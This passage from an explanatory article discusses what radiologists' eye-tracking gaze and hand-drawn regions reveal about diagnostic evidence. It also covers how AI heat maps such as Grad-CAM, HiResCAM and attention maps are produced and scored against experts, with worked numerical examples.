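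Litchfield and Donovan wondered whether the glimpse had been redundant, since the observers knew that the next image would be another chest X-ray. In a third experiment they mixed chest X-rays, brain scans and X-rays of broken bones. The observers were 22 students and 19 experienced radiographers, professionals who take medical images, who had also been trained to detect disease. The radiographers found 56 per cent of the abnormalities after a glimpse and 59 per cent without one. The students found 28 per cent after a glimpse and 32 per cent without one. The drop was small but statistically significant across the two groups. Litchfield and Donovan suggest that the glimpse drew attention to normal structures that resemble disease.

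Sheridan and Reingold argue that the results contradict only the idea that global analysis happens just in the first glance. In several versions of the theory, this analysis continues throughout the reading, and experts might use it to compare a suspicious spot with the tissue around it. The small window would have prevented those comparisons and left people to rely on an imperfect memory of the glimpse.

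A study of everyday scenes lends this some support. In *The effect of the first glimpse at a scene on eye movements during search* (Hillstrom, Scholey and colleagues, 2012), some people searched with the whole scene in view and others through a window showing only part of it. A glimpse beforehand improved the aim of at least the first four fixations for people searching through the window. It improved only the second fixation for people who had the whole scene in view, presumably because they could see where to look next and didn't need the memory.

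The experiments tested whether a glimpse helps people find a lesion, not whether it tells them one is present. People got credit only if they pressed the button while looking directly at the lesion. A radiologist who correctly sensed that an X-ray was abnormal, but not where, would have received no credit for it. Nodules can also appear almost anywhere in the lungs, so a glimpse of an X-ray helps less in finding one than a glimpse of a kitchen helps in finding a kettle.

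### Looking without seeing

In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for nodules, and sorted the missed nodules into three classes. In a search error, the eyes never stop at the nodule. In a recognition error, they stop there briefly and move on. In a decision error, they stay longer, but the clinician still does not report the nodule. The team set the boundary between a brief and a long stay at 480 milliseconds.

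Wolfe and colleagues applied the same classes to misses on mammograms. Their 17 readers included six breast specialists and seven trainees. Each reader looked at 80 mammograms, 60 of which had a cancerous mass, and either clicked on a mass or called the image normal. The readers clicked on about 60 per cent of the masses.

| Class of miss | Chest X-rays, 1978 | Mammograms, all misses | Mammograms, reader called the image normal |
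|---|---|---|---|
| Search error (never looked at) | 30% | 34% | 25% |
| Recognition error (looked at briefly) | 25% | 27% | 25% |
| Decision error (looked at for longer) | 45% | 39% | 50% |

The last column leaves out trials in which the reader clicked on the wrong spot. A click ended the trial, so some of those readers might otherwise have found the real mass. The proportions in that column match those Krupinski reported in 1996 for expert readers of mammograms. The exact match is partly luck, because her three experts missed only eight cancers between them. Still, in every column, readers had looked at most of the lesions they missed.

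The boundaries between the classes are less certain. Wolfe and colleagues counted a mass as looked at if the reader's eyes landed inside a box around it or within 1.5 degrees of its centre. A wider margin would have reclassified some search errors as recognition or decision errors. The time limit is also a convention. Earlier research on chest X-rays found that 300 milliseconds of direct viewing was enough to detect 85 per cent of nodules, so a reader who looks for 400 milliseconds may have had time to consider the lesion and reject it.

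A long look at one place suggests that something there caught the reader's interest. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists benefited from being shown places they had looked at for a long time but not marked, so the recordings contained useful information that their reports lacked. Other studies, in different settings, found that feedback about eye movements helped little.

The best-known case of looking without seeing comes from a study led by the psychologist Trafton Drew, in which 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice a picture of a gorilla in a lung CT scan. The gorilla was about 48 times the size of an average nodule. A CT scan shows the body as a stack of thin slices, and the gorilla spanned five of them. Radiologists spent nearly six seconds on those five slices on average.

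The gorilla experiment shows that an expert can look at something conspicuous without noticing it. A gaze map of the scan would have shown a warm patch over the gorilla, even though it played no part in the diagnosis. The experiment doesn't measure how often radiologists miss real diseases, because they were searching for small white spots and the gorilla was a large, dark shape that would not appear in a real scan.

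Radiologists can also look near a real nodule without noticing it. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports on a study in which radiologists searched CT scans containing 157 nodules. Each radiologist's gaze came close to between 86 and 143 of the nodules. One radiologist recognised 47 of the 100 nodules their gaze came close to, and another recognised 103 of 124.

### Seeing without looking

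Eye trackers don't measure how far from each fixation a reader takes in information. Researchers therefore have to assume a size for this useful field of view when they estimate how much of an image a reader has examined.

Even for lung nodules on chest X-rays, estimates differ on how far from the point of gaze viewers can detect them. Wu and Wolfe cite one study in which the most effective field for detecting faint nodules had a radius of 3.5 degrees. In another, researchers showed each X-ray for 300 milliseconds, about as long as one fixation, and detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the point of gaze. Sheridan and Reingold report that experts in that study detected some nodules at 15 degrees.

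The choice of radius makes a large difference to how much of an image counts as examined. The mammograms in the study by Wolfe and colleagues measured about 17 by 21 degrees. A circle with a radius of 2 degrees covers about 3 per cent of that area, one of 3.5 degrees covers about 10 per cent, and one of 5 degrees covers about 21 per cent. If a reader made ten fixations whose circles did not overlap, they would have examined a third of the image using the smallest radius and all of it using either of the others.

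No single radius is right for every case. A large, bright mass in fatty tissue is visible many degrees from where the reader is looking, while a faint one in dense tissue may require a direct look. Surrounding detail also interferes with recognition, so the radius can be smaller in one part of a mammogram than in another.

Wolfe and colleagues distinguish three areas around a fixation that researchers often treat as one. The first is where the reader could recognise the target if they attended to it. The second is where their attention might go while their eyes stay still. The third is where their eyes are likely to move next. Most older estimates describe the first area, but a claim about the evidence a reader used depends on the second, because a reader may not attend to a mass they could easily recognise.

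### A nearby look is no guarantee

If readers processed everything in their useful field of view, a mass close to the point of gaze should attract the next eye movement. Wolfe and colleagues found that when the eyes were 2 degrees from a mass the reader had not yet looked at, the next movement went to it only about 30 per cent of the time. In trials where the reader went on to find the mass, the eyes reached it within three movements only about 60 per cent of the time from fixations 2 to 3 degrees away.

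One explanation is that the field was smaller than 2 degrees, so readers got no information about a nearby mass. To test this, Wolfe and colleagues calculated how often the eyes would reach a mass if readers were only moving between plausible places. They paired each fixation with a mass location taken at random from the set of images and counted how often the next jump landed there. This rate was far lower than the observed rate, so readers were picking up some information about nearby masses, but unreliably.

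Wolfe and colleagues compare the process to picking apples. A person picks some of the apples on a tree and moves on before it is bare, and a reader seems to sample the area around each fixation in the same way. Longer fixations did not help. If anything, the next jump was less likely to go to the mass after one.

They used these results to build a different kind of map, which estimates the probability that the reader processed each part of the image. For one fixation, the probability was at most about 0.25 at the point of gaze and fell to about 0.05 at a distance of 10 degrees. For several fixations, the combined probability is:

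*P*(processed) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If a reader has a 0.25 probability of processing a spot each time they fixate on it, the probability that they process it at least once in three fixations is 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58. A standard gaze map would show that spot as one of the hottest in the image, yet on this estimate there is a 42 per cent chance that the reader never processed it.

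The exact values depend on questionable assumptions. The formula treats fixations as independent, although a reader who has dismissed a spot once may be less likely to consider it again. In some trials the map gave a probability close to 1 for a mass that the reader missed without ever looking straight at it. Comparisons between groups of trials are safer. Readers covered about as much of the image when they missed a mass and called the image normal as when they correctly called an image normal. This held when the team assumed a field with a radius of 2 or 5 degrees instead. Most of these misses therefore did not happen because readers stopped searching too soon.

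### What a gaze map can show about an expert's evidence

A bright area on a gaze map is good evidence that the reader had a chance to inspect that part of the image in detail, but it does not show what they concluded. It could be a cancer they recognised, a harmless lookalike they rejected, or normal tissue they used for comparison. The reader's report can narrow this down. If a radiologist looks at a spot for a second while describing a nodule there, it is reasonable to infer that the spot contributed to the finding.

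The meaning of a dark area in a gaze record depends on the type of evidence. For small findings, it suggests that the reader did not use whatever was there. In the CT study reported by Diagnostic Imaging, 990 of 992 correctly detected nodules lay within 50 pixels of a point where the radiologist had looked. Radiologists may have first noticed some of these nodules in their peripheral vision, but the recording still included the locations. They searched only about 27 per cent of the lung tissue on average, so for this task a gaze record excludes most of the lung.

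A dark area on a gaze map means much less when the evidence is spread over a wide area, such as a difference between the two lungs or the general texture of a breast, because a reader can take in a broad pattern without stopping at each part of it. A model may therefore have used the same evidence as the radiologist even if its heat map highlights tissue that the radiologist never looked at directly. When the heat map does match the radiologist's gaze, the model may still have responded to something that the radiologist looked at and rejected, or never noticed.

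Researchers can test whether experts need the tissue around their fixations by hiding it. Sheridan and Reingold cite an experiment in which radiologists viewed some chest X-rays whole and others as six segments shown one at a time. The radiologists were less accurate with the segments, even though they could look directly at every part of the lungs.

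## How an expert's gaze compares with the region the expert marks

The REFLACX dataset of chest X-ray readings contains both gaze data and outlines of findings from the same radiologists on the same images, so researchers can compare the two directly. If both show the evidence for a finding, they should largely overlap.

### Making the REFLACX dataset

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues built the dataset because outlines are expensive, since an expert has to draw each one, whereas an eye tracker could in principle collect gaze during ordinary work. The team took X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection from a Boston hospital. All five radiologists read the same 59 images in a first trial round and the same 50 in a second. Each then read about 500 images that the others did not. The dataset has 3,032 readings with usable gaze data, covering 2,616 images.

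For each image, the radiologist dictated a report in their own words while the tracker recorded their gaze from the moment the image appeared. They then selected the abnormalities from a list, drew ellipses around them, and rated how certain they were of each one. They had to include any they had forgotten to mention in the report, but could not return to the dictation.

The gaze recording therefore includes the time before the radiologist had reached any conclusion, while the ellipses all came afterwards.

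The setting was simpler than a hospital reading room. The radiologists saw one frontal view on one screen, without earlier X-rays or information about the patient, so the recordings don't include the looking back and forth between images that is common in practice.

### How well readers agree on a region

The two trial rounds show how much an ellipse depends on who draws it. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of radiologists, with the number of images in brackets. Overlap is the area their two regions share divided by the area the regions cover together.

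| What the radiologists outlined | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and lungs together | 0.92 (59) | 0.92 (50) |
| Enlarged heart | 0.75 (20) | 0.75 (20) |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus) | 0.36 (25) | 0.37 (17) |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.29 (33) | 0.37 (19) |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.25 (11) | 0.36 (11) |

If two regions are the same size, an overlap of 0.75 means each covers about 86 per cent of the other, and an overlap of 0.36 means each covers a little over half.

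The figures are probably low because oedema and consolidation often fade into the surrounding tissue, while the heart has a visible edge. Careless drawing does not explain them, because the same radiologists agreed closely on the heart and lungs. Region size is also a less likely reason. A large region scores higher than a small one for the same error in centimetres, but oedema can fill much of both lungs.

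Even these figures overstate the agreement, because they include only pairs of radiologists who both thought the finding was at least possible, and radiologists often disagreed about that too. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.55 for an enlarged heart in both rounds. For oedema, it was 0.22 in the first round and 0.10 in the second. A model's heat map for oedema could therefore score badly against one radiologist's ellipse and well against another's.

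Readers of cancer scans also disagree about what to mark. For *GazeXPErT*, a trainee and an experienced specialist each read the same 346 whole-body scans. They agreed on only 67 per cent of the lesions that either of them marked, even when any overlap counted as a match. Almost all the disagreements were about small lesions, most under a centimetre across.

### One reader's gaze against the same reader's ellipse

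To test whether gaze shows where disease is, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared gaze maps of whole readings with the ellipses on 96 images and found an average correlation of 0.380. They then replaced each gaze map with the average of all the gaze maps, shifted and scaled to fit the patient's chest. That average contains no information about the individual patient's disease, but its correlation with the ellipses was still 0.326. Much of the match therefore arises because radiologists spend their time on the parts of the chest where disease usually occurs.

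*From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* examines 987 individual findings in 398 patients, each of which a REFLACX radiologist had mentioned in the report and outlined. The table shows how often the highest point of each map fell inside the radiologist's own ellipse, and how much the ellipse overlapped with the region the team derived from the map.

| Map | Peak inside the ellipse | Overlap |
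|---|---|---|
| Gaze over the whole reading | 40.6% | 0.20 |
| Usual location of the finding, without gaze | 50.4% | 0.27 |
| Gaze from around the time of dictation | 62.1% | 0.28 |
| Whole-reading gaze, weighted by usual location | 67.2% | 0.31 |
| Gaze weighted by dictation time, usual location and words such as "left" | 79.2% | 0.34 |
| Gaze weighted by a learned selector | 82.5% | 0.36 |

The peak of the whole-reading map missed the ellipse in most cases, although the radiologists had at least one fixation inside the ellipse for 99.5 per cent of the findings. The typical reading had 114 fixations, and the few on any one finding were easily outweighed by the rest.

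The map of usual locations did better than an expert's whole-reading gaze, though it used no gaze data. The team made it by averaging the ellipses that radiologists had drawn for the same finding in other patients. Every patient with a given finding gets the same map, so a model that knew only the name of the finding could beat the expert's gaze on this test without looking at the image.

### Picking out the gaze that belongs to a finding

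The dictation helps sort the fixations because radiologists tend to look at a finding shortly before they name it. In 200 of the REFLACX readings, the share of gaze inside the relevant ellipse peaked about 2.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned the finding.

*Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* reports that radiologists usually look all over the image before they start dictating. As they dictate, they mostly look at the area that the current sentence describes, but near the end of the sentence their eyes may move on to the subject of the next one. This limits how well any time window can separate one finding from the next. In that study, the best window gave an average overlap of only 0.233 with the ellipses the experts marked.

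The learned selector in the table is a small neural network that sets the weight of each fixation. Its inputs are the position, duration and timing of the fixations, the name of the finding, and words from the report such as "left" or "upper", but not the X-ray itself. The 82.5 per cent therefore reflects the radiologist's description of the location as well as the gaze.

The gaze recording still matters a great deal. For the 948 findings that had a match, the team replaced the recording with recordings from other patients who had the same finding and the same location words in their reports, and the peak landed inside the ellipse 28 percentage points less often. Those patients' lesions also differed in size and shape, so gaze may not account for the whole drop. But a version of the selector that received only the name of the finding and the timing, duration and speed of the eye movements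 still reached 73 per cent. When and how long a radiologist looks at a place are evidently much of the information about which finding the look belongs to.

Even with the learned selector, the overlap was only 0.36, about the same as the overlap between two radiologists' ellipses for consolidation. The comparison is rough because 0.36 is an average over many kinds of finding.

### Would an expert pass the overlap test?

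In about 59 per cent of cases, a heat map that perfectly matched a radiologist's gaze over the whole reading would miss the ellipse the same radiologist drew. So gaze and marked regions are not interchangeable standards for judging a model, even when they come from the same person.

A model that fails as often as an expert is not necessarily as good, because a heat map usually relates to one finding, whereas an expert's reading covers everything in the image. The patients in this test had about two and a half findings each, but a gaze map has only one highest point. If a patient has fluid at the base of the left lung and a nodule at the top of the right, that point can fall inside only one of the two ellipses, so even a flawless reader would score 50 per cent.

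Radiologists must also check places where they find nothing. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* describes a common routine for chest X-rays that covers the airways, breathing, circulation, diaphragm, and external and foreign material. The radiologist divides each lung into three zones and follows the faint white lines in each zone from top to bottom, because missing lines can be a sign of a collapsed lung. All of this looking adds to the gaze map, but the radiologist draws ellipses only around the abnormal places.

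Disease changes where radiologists look, but the effect can be spread over a large area of the image. In *Creation and Validation of a Chest X-Ray Dataset with Eye-tracking*, Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) recorded one radiologist reading 1,083 chest X-rays, split equally among normal, pneumonia and heart failure cases. The radiologist made more fixations on the images of sick patients, mostly on the lungs and heart. You'd expect to find the evidence there, but those organs take up much of a chest X-ray.

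Gaze from around the time of dictation is fairer to compare with a heat map for one finding. Its peak still fell outside the ellipse 38 per cent of the time. Some of those misses must come from imperfect timing or tracker error, but in others the radiologist may have been looking outside the ellipse for evidence about the finding. The data cannot distinguish these two kinds of miss.

### Selecting a lesion by looking at it

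The readers in *GazeXPErT* pointed with their eyes, so there is less doubt about which lesion they meant. Six trainees and seven specialists read PET/CT scans, which combine an image of how much sugar tissues absorb with a CT scan of the anatomy. Tumours often absorb a lot of sugar and show up as bright spots. To mark a spot, the reader looked at it and pressed a key. The software then put a box around the nearest bright region, which the reader could accept, reject or resize.

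In the test set, the last gaze point recorded before the key press was on the lesion only 6 per cent of the time, and its average distance from the target was about 1.1 degrees of visual angle. Many of the lesions were small, and they appeared and disappeared as the reader scrolled through the slices. A reader can also select a lesion without looking at its exact centre. A test that required the gaze point to land on the lesion would count about 94 per cent of these selections as misses, even though the readers had found the lesions.

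This also affects how to interpret the dataset's best-known figure, that readers spent less than 8 per cent of their time looking at tumours. If the calculation counts only gaze points that landed exactly on a tumour, it leaves out much of the time readers spent inspecting one. The paper attributes the remaining time to a search of the whole body for corroborating clues. Readers probably spent some of it that way, but they also had to search the rest of the body for further tumours, and gaze alone does not show which they were doing.

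### How similarly different experts look

How closely radiologists' gaze agrees depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* compared the gaze of the five REFLACX radiologists on 41 images that all of them had read. The correlation between their gaze paths averaged 0.55 for horizontal position and 0.58 for vertical position, which the paper calls moderate agreement. But the average similarity between smoothed maps of their gaze was above 0.90.

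To make the smoothed maps, the team grouped nearby fixations into clusters and replaced each cluster with a blurred spot whose width depended on the size of the cluster. This reduces the effect of tracker noise, but it also hides real differences. The measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for maps with identical patterns and 0 for maps that share no area. For two round spots of equal width σ whose centres are a distance *d* apart, it is:

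similarity = exp(−*d*² / 4σ²)

If two radiologists look at places 3 centimetres apart, increasing σ from 2 to 6 centimetres raises the similarity from 0.57 to 0.94, even though their behaviour stays the same.

All five radiologists also spent most of their time on the middle of the image, where the lungs and heart are. A similarity above 0.90 therefore means that they looked at much the same areas, but not necessarily that they inspected the same details or relied on the same evidence.

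### Where a finding is and why the reader suspected it

A marked region shows where a finding is, but not what made the expert suspect it. For a lung nodule the two are nearly the same, because the radiologist saw a small white spot and drew an ellipse around it. If a model reports the nodule while its heat map highlights the other lung, the mismatch needs an explanation.

An expert's gaze can differ from the marked region even when radiologists agree on that region. In REFLACX, they agreed most closely on the ellipse for an enlarged heart. Radiologists commonly judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the chest's. The ellipse encloses the heart but leaves out the edges of the chest, which they also need for the comparison.

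The gap is wider for diffuse findings. According to *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, telling oedema from pneumonia often involves checking whether the cloudy areas are symmetrical, how large the heart is, and whether the blood vessels are congested. An ellipse around a cloudy area marks what the radiologist was trying to explain, but some of the evidence for choosing oedema over pneumonia is in the heart, the vessels and the other lung. It is also hard to tell where a cloudy area ends, which would help to explain why radiologists' ellipses for oedema overlap so little.

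PET/CT scans raise a similar problem, because inflamed lymph nodes and a type of fat can absorb a lot of sugar, as cancer does. *GazeXPErT* therefore treats looking at a bright spot, recognising it as suspicious and deciding that it is cancer as separate steps. To decide, readers have to compare the spot with the anatomy on the CT scan. Two readers could draw identical boxes around a spot and disagree about what it is.

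When the evidence is a difference between the two sides of the body, an expert needs to look at both. One recording in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* shows radiologists examining a cloudy area at the base of the left lung. They looked at the left base first, then at the same place on the right, which provided a normal reference. An outline of the finding would include only the left side.

Comparing the two breasts is likewise a standard part of breast imaging. *Bilateral-Asymmetry-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Breast Cancer Classification on Chest CT* describes a model that computes numerical features for each breast and uses both the left-right average and the absolute difference, |*L* − *R*|, of each feature. If a feature is 0.8 on the left and 0.3 on the right, the difference is 0.5. Raising the right value to 0.8 would reduce the difference to 0 without any change on the left. A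 faithful heat map for the difference would therefore have to highlight both breasts, but an overlap test against a tumour outlined on the left would count everything highlighted on the right as an error.

Some of the evidence for a diagnosis may not be in the image, in which case no marked region could contain all of it. Karargyris and colleagues took their diagnoses of pneumonia and heart failure from hospital discharge records, because a chest X-ray alone may not be specific enough to establish either. The doctors who made those diagnoses could also consider bedside examinations and laboratory results.

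Gaze can preserve some of the evidence that a marked region leaves out, such as the look at the healthy right lung. But methods that clean up gaze by matching it to ellipses tend to remove that evidence. The learned selector in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* was best at placing the peak inside the ellipse, and its training rewarded it for putting weight on fixations there. If a radiologist checked the right lung to confirm a finding on the left, the training treated that look as noise. The paper cautions that the ellipses do not show the diagnostic purpose of each fixation. Its 82.5 per cent figure measures how well gaze can recover the location of a finding, and a selector that kept all the evidence the radiologist used might well have scored lower.

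## How a model's heat map is made and scored against a human region

An overlap test depends as much on the heat map as on the expert's region. A neural network takes in every pixel each time it runs, so it has no fixations to record, and software has to calculate the heat map from the network's internal numbers. The common methods for doing this estimate different things, and researchers can choose from several scores to compare the map with an expert's region.

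### Input gradients

One early method measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model simple enough to read directly, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The size of each weight then shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but for very small changes to a particular image it behaves roughly like one. The weights of that approximation are the gradient, the rate at which the score *S* changes as each pixel *x*ᵢ changes:

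*M*(*i*) = |∂*S* / ∂*x*ᵢ|

The calculation takes one backward pass through the network and gives one value per pixel, so the map has the same resolution as the network's input image.

But a pixel can contribute to the score even if changing it slightly would not change the score. Suppose a score is the sum of two signs of disease, each worth up to 1, but is capped at 1. If both signs are at full strength, the sum is 2, and a slight change to either sign leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, and the map is blank over the only evidence the model used. Taking the gradient's absolute value also hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

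In deep networks, gradients can vary erratically from pixel to pixel. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) compare the resulting maps to white noise and note that in practice the maps are not specific to the class they are meant to explain.

### Grad-CAM

Most comparisons with radiologists use Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks. These networks pass small filters over the image, layer after layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place. Grad-CAM takes the last and most abstract set of feature maps and proceeds as follows:

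1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over all the cells of a feature map *A*ᵏ to get a single weight, αₖ.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up, and replace negative values with 0.

*H* = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

The grid in the original networks was 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray 42 centimetres wide, each cell would be 3 centimetres across, wider than many lung nodules. Software enlarges the grid smoothly to fit the image, which makes it look more precise than it is. Each cell also draws on a much larger area of the image than the square it occupies, so heat in one place may reflect evidence from around it. The last step removes negative values, so the map doesn't show features that counted against the disease.

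Draelos and Carin showed that Grad-CAM's averaging step can put heat in places that contributed nothing to the score. For example, a network might have one feature map of two cells, with the pattern strong in the left cell (4) and weak in the right one (1). If the final layer gives the left cell a weight of 0 and the right cell a weight of 2, the score is 0 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 2, all of it from the right cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, 0 and 2, and multiplies both cells by the result, 1, so the left cell ends up four times as hot as the right one.

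Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives 0 and 2. They prove that for networks with a single final layer after the convolutions, this recovers each location's contribution to the score. The flaw in Grad-CAM doesn't affect the many popular networks, including ResNet-50, that average each feature map over all its cells before the final layer. In those networks, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing and the two methods produce the same map.

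### Attention weights

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. The model that Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) tested in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. Doubling the image's width and height gives a 28 by 28 grid. An additional token, the class token, collects information for the final decision. In each layer, the network computes how much of each patch's information to pass to the class token:

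*a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*·*k*ₘ / √*d*)

information passed on = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *q* comes from the class token, *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ come from patch *j*, and *d* is the number of entries in *q*. The weights *a*ⱼ are positive and add up to 1, and an attention map usually shows their values in the last layer.

The map leaves out *v*ⱼ, the information that the weight multiplies. A patch with a weight of 0.6 contributes almost nothing if its *v*ⱼ is close to zero, and can matter less than a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a large *v*ⱼ. By the last layer, the tokens have exchanged information many times, so the token for one patch may carry evidence from another. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that the weights are not tied to any particular output, so the map is the same whether you ask why the model gave cancer a high score or why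 it gave "no lesion" a low one.

Some bright spots on attention maps have little to do with the image at that location. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that transformers reuse uninformative background patches for internal calculations. The tokens for these patches have unusually large values, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) notes that they receive excessive attention. According to an account that *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines, these tokens keep little information about their own patch and instead hold information about the whole image. A hot spot in the black corner of an X-ray might therefore mean that the network stored a summary of the lungs there. Darcet and colleagues removed the spots by giving the network extra tokens for these calculations.

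Researchers had already disputed whether attention weights explain anything in models that classify text. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared the weights with gradients and with the change in output after deleting a word. According to a summary in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), attention often did not correlate with gradient measures, and completely different weights could often produce the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith altered the weights in trained models and concluded that they are only a noisy predictor of an input's importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results do not rule attention out as an explanation, and proposed four tests for when it can serve as one. The text models in this debate mostly had a single attention step. A vision transformer has many, so the weights from one layer describe a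 smaller part of the calculation.

Researchers have since combined attention with gradients across all layers, but they disagree about which map is best for a transformer. Chung and colleagues compared maps with experts' boxes and found that Grad-CAM did worst. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that, on blood-cell and breast ultrasound images, Grad-CAM was more precise than a method that combines attention and gradients.

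### Four ways to score a heat map

Let *H*(*x*) be the heat at pixel *x*, which is never negative, and let *R* be the expert's region.

The pointing game looks only at the hottest pixel. The map scores a hit if that pixel is inside *R* and a miss otherwise, and the result for a set of images is:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game. It notes that a map can score a hit without covering the whole object, and that the score does not depend on whether the model classified the image correctly. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses a stricter version that counts every highlighted point, because earlier researchers had found the original too easy.

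Intersection over union is the measure of overlap that REFLACX used to compare radiologists' ellipses. A heat map has no edge, so the researcher first has to create one by choosing a threshold *t* and keeping the set *T* of pixels where *H*(*x*) ≥ *t*:

overlap = area of (*T* ∩ *R*) / area of (*T* ∪ *R*)

Another score needs no threshold and measures the share of the heat that falls inside the region:

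share = Σ*H*(*x*) over *R* / Σ*H*(*x*) over the whole image

To compare the heat map with a gaze map *G*, researchers often use the ordinary correlation coefficient, where *H̄* and *Ḡ* are the averages of the two maps:

*r* = Σ(*H*(*x*) − *H̄*)(*G*(*x*) − *Ḡ*) / √[Σ(*H*(*x*) − *H̄*)² × Σ(*G*(*x*) − *Ḡ*)²]

The correlation stays the same if you double all the heat values or add a constant to them. It measures whether heat and gaze rise and fall in the same places, but it doesn't measure how much of the heat is spread over the rest of the image.

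### A worked example with eight patches

In this example, an image consists of eight equal patches, and a lesion exactly fills one of them. The expert looks only at that patch and outlines it. The table shows how four heat maps would score.

| Heat map | Share of heat in the region | Pointing game | Overlap, threshold at 50% of maximum | Overlap, threshold at 15% of maximum | Correlation with gaze |
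|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal heat in all eight patches | 12.5% | Tie | 0.125 | 0.125 | Undefined |
| Three times as much heat in the lesion patch | 30% | Hit | 1.0 | 0.125 | 1.0 |
| All heat in the lesion patch | 100% | Hit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All heat in one other patch | 0% | Miss | 0 | 0 | −0.14 |

If every patch has the same heat, they all pass either threshold, so the thresholded map covers the whole image and the overlap is one eighth. The correlation is undefined because the heat doesn't vary.

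Tripling the lesion patch's weight gives it a weight of 3, while the other seven patches have a weight of 1 each. The weights add up to 10, so the lesion patch has 30 per cent of the heat. With the threshold at half the maximum, the cut-off is 1.5. Only the lesion patch exceeds it, so the overlap is perfect. The correlation is perfect too, even though 70 per cent of the heat is outside the region. Selvaraju and colleagues used a threshold of 15 per cent of the maximum to draw boxes around objects. Here that gives a cut-off of 0.45, which every patch exceeds, so the overlap of the same map drops from 1.0 to 0.125.

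The result of the pointing game can depend on an even smaller difference. If the lesion patch has a weight of 1.01 and the others have 1, the map scores a hit, even though only 12.6 per cent of its heat is in the region. If a different patch has the weight of 1.01 and the lesion patch has 1, the map scores a miss.

If all four maps are faithful, the first could come from a model that adds up weak but real evidence from the whole breast, as radiologists may do when they do better than chance on patches without a lesion. That map would fail most versions of the test. The fourth map would score even lower, though it could also come from a model that relies on a real sign of disease the expert missed.

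The third map could come from a model that has learned nothing about lesions. Suppose a doctor took a tissue sample at an earlier visit and left a small metal clip to mark the spot. If most women with clips in the training data had cancer, the model could have learned to respond to the clip. When the clip is inside the expert's box, the map then gets a perfect score on every measure. A finer map might reveal the clip, but a Grad-CAM cell several centimetres wide would not distinguish it from the surrounding tissue.

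### Plausibility and faithfulness

The four formulas use only the heat map and the expert's region or gaze, so they measure how plausible the map is to people but cannot test whether it is faithful to the model.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. A plausible but unfaithful map is especially risky in medicine because it gives the doctor no reason to doubt it.

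A map can even be plausible with no model behind it, as the map of usual locations in the REFLACX data was.

Heat maps of a real model can also be similarly plausible but differ in faithfulness. Poolpol and colleagues applied seven heat-map methods to one breast MRI classifier. On a scan with a malignant tumour, every method designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion. But when the team removed the areas each method rated most important, the effect on the model's confidence differed substantially between methods. A radiologist would have had little basis for choosing between them by checking only whether the heat was on the tumour.

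### Heat maps compared with experts' regions

For each of four kinds of medical image, Chung and colleagues asked medical experts to draw boxes around the disease in 50 images. They then scored heat maps from vision transformers that had learned the same task from different starting points. The table shows the results for attention maps on images of the lower oesophagus, where the task was to detect inflammation.

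| How training began | Accuracy | Pointing game | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 69% | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| After unlabelled photographs (DINO method) | 85% | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| After labelled photographs | 85% | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| After unlabelled photographs (MAE method) | 86% | 0.82 | 0.59 |

The least accurate model did best at the pointing game but had the lowest overlap. Chung and colleagues explain that the boxes for this disease were large and included uninflamed tissue, so a map could score a hit without being precise.

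Small lesions cause the opposite problem. On breast MRI, the DINO model's attention map scored 0.52 on the pointing game but had an overlap of only 0.07. To calculate overlap, the team kept the hottest 5 per cent of pixels and drew the smallest box that enclosed them all. If a tumour fills 1 per cent of an image, a box enclosing 5 per cent of the pixels cannot have an overlap above 0.2, even if it covers the whole tumour. A few stray hot pixels would stretch the box and lower the overlap further.

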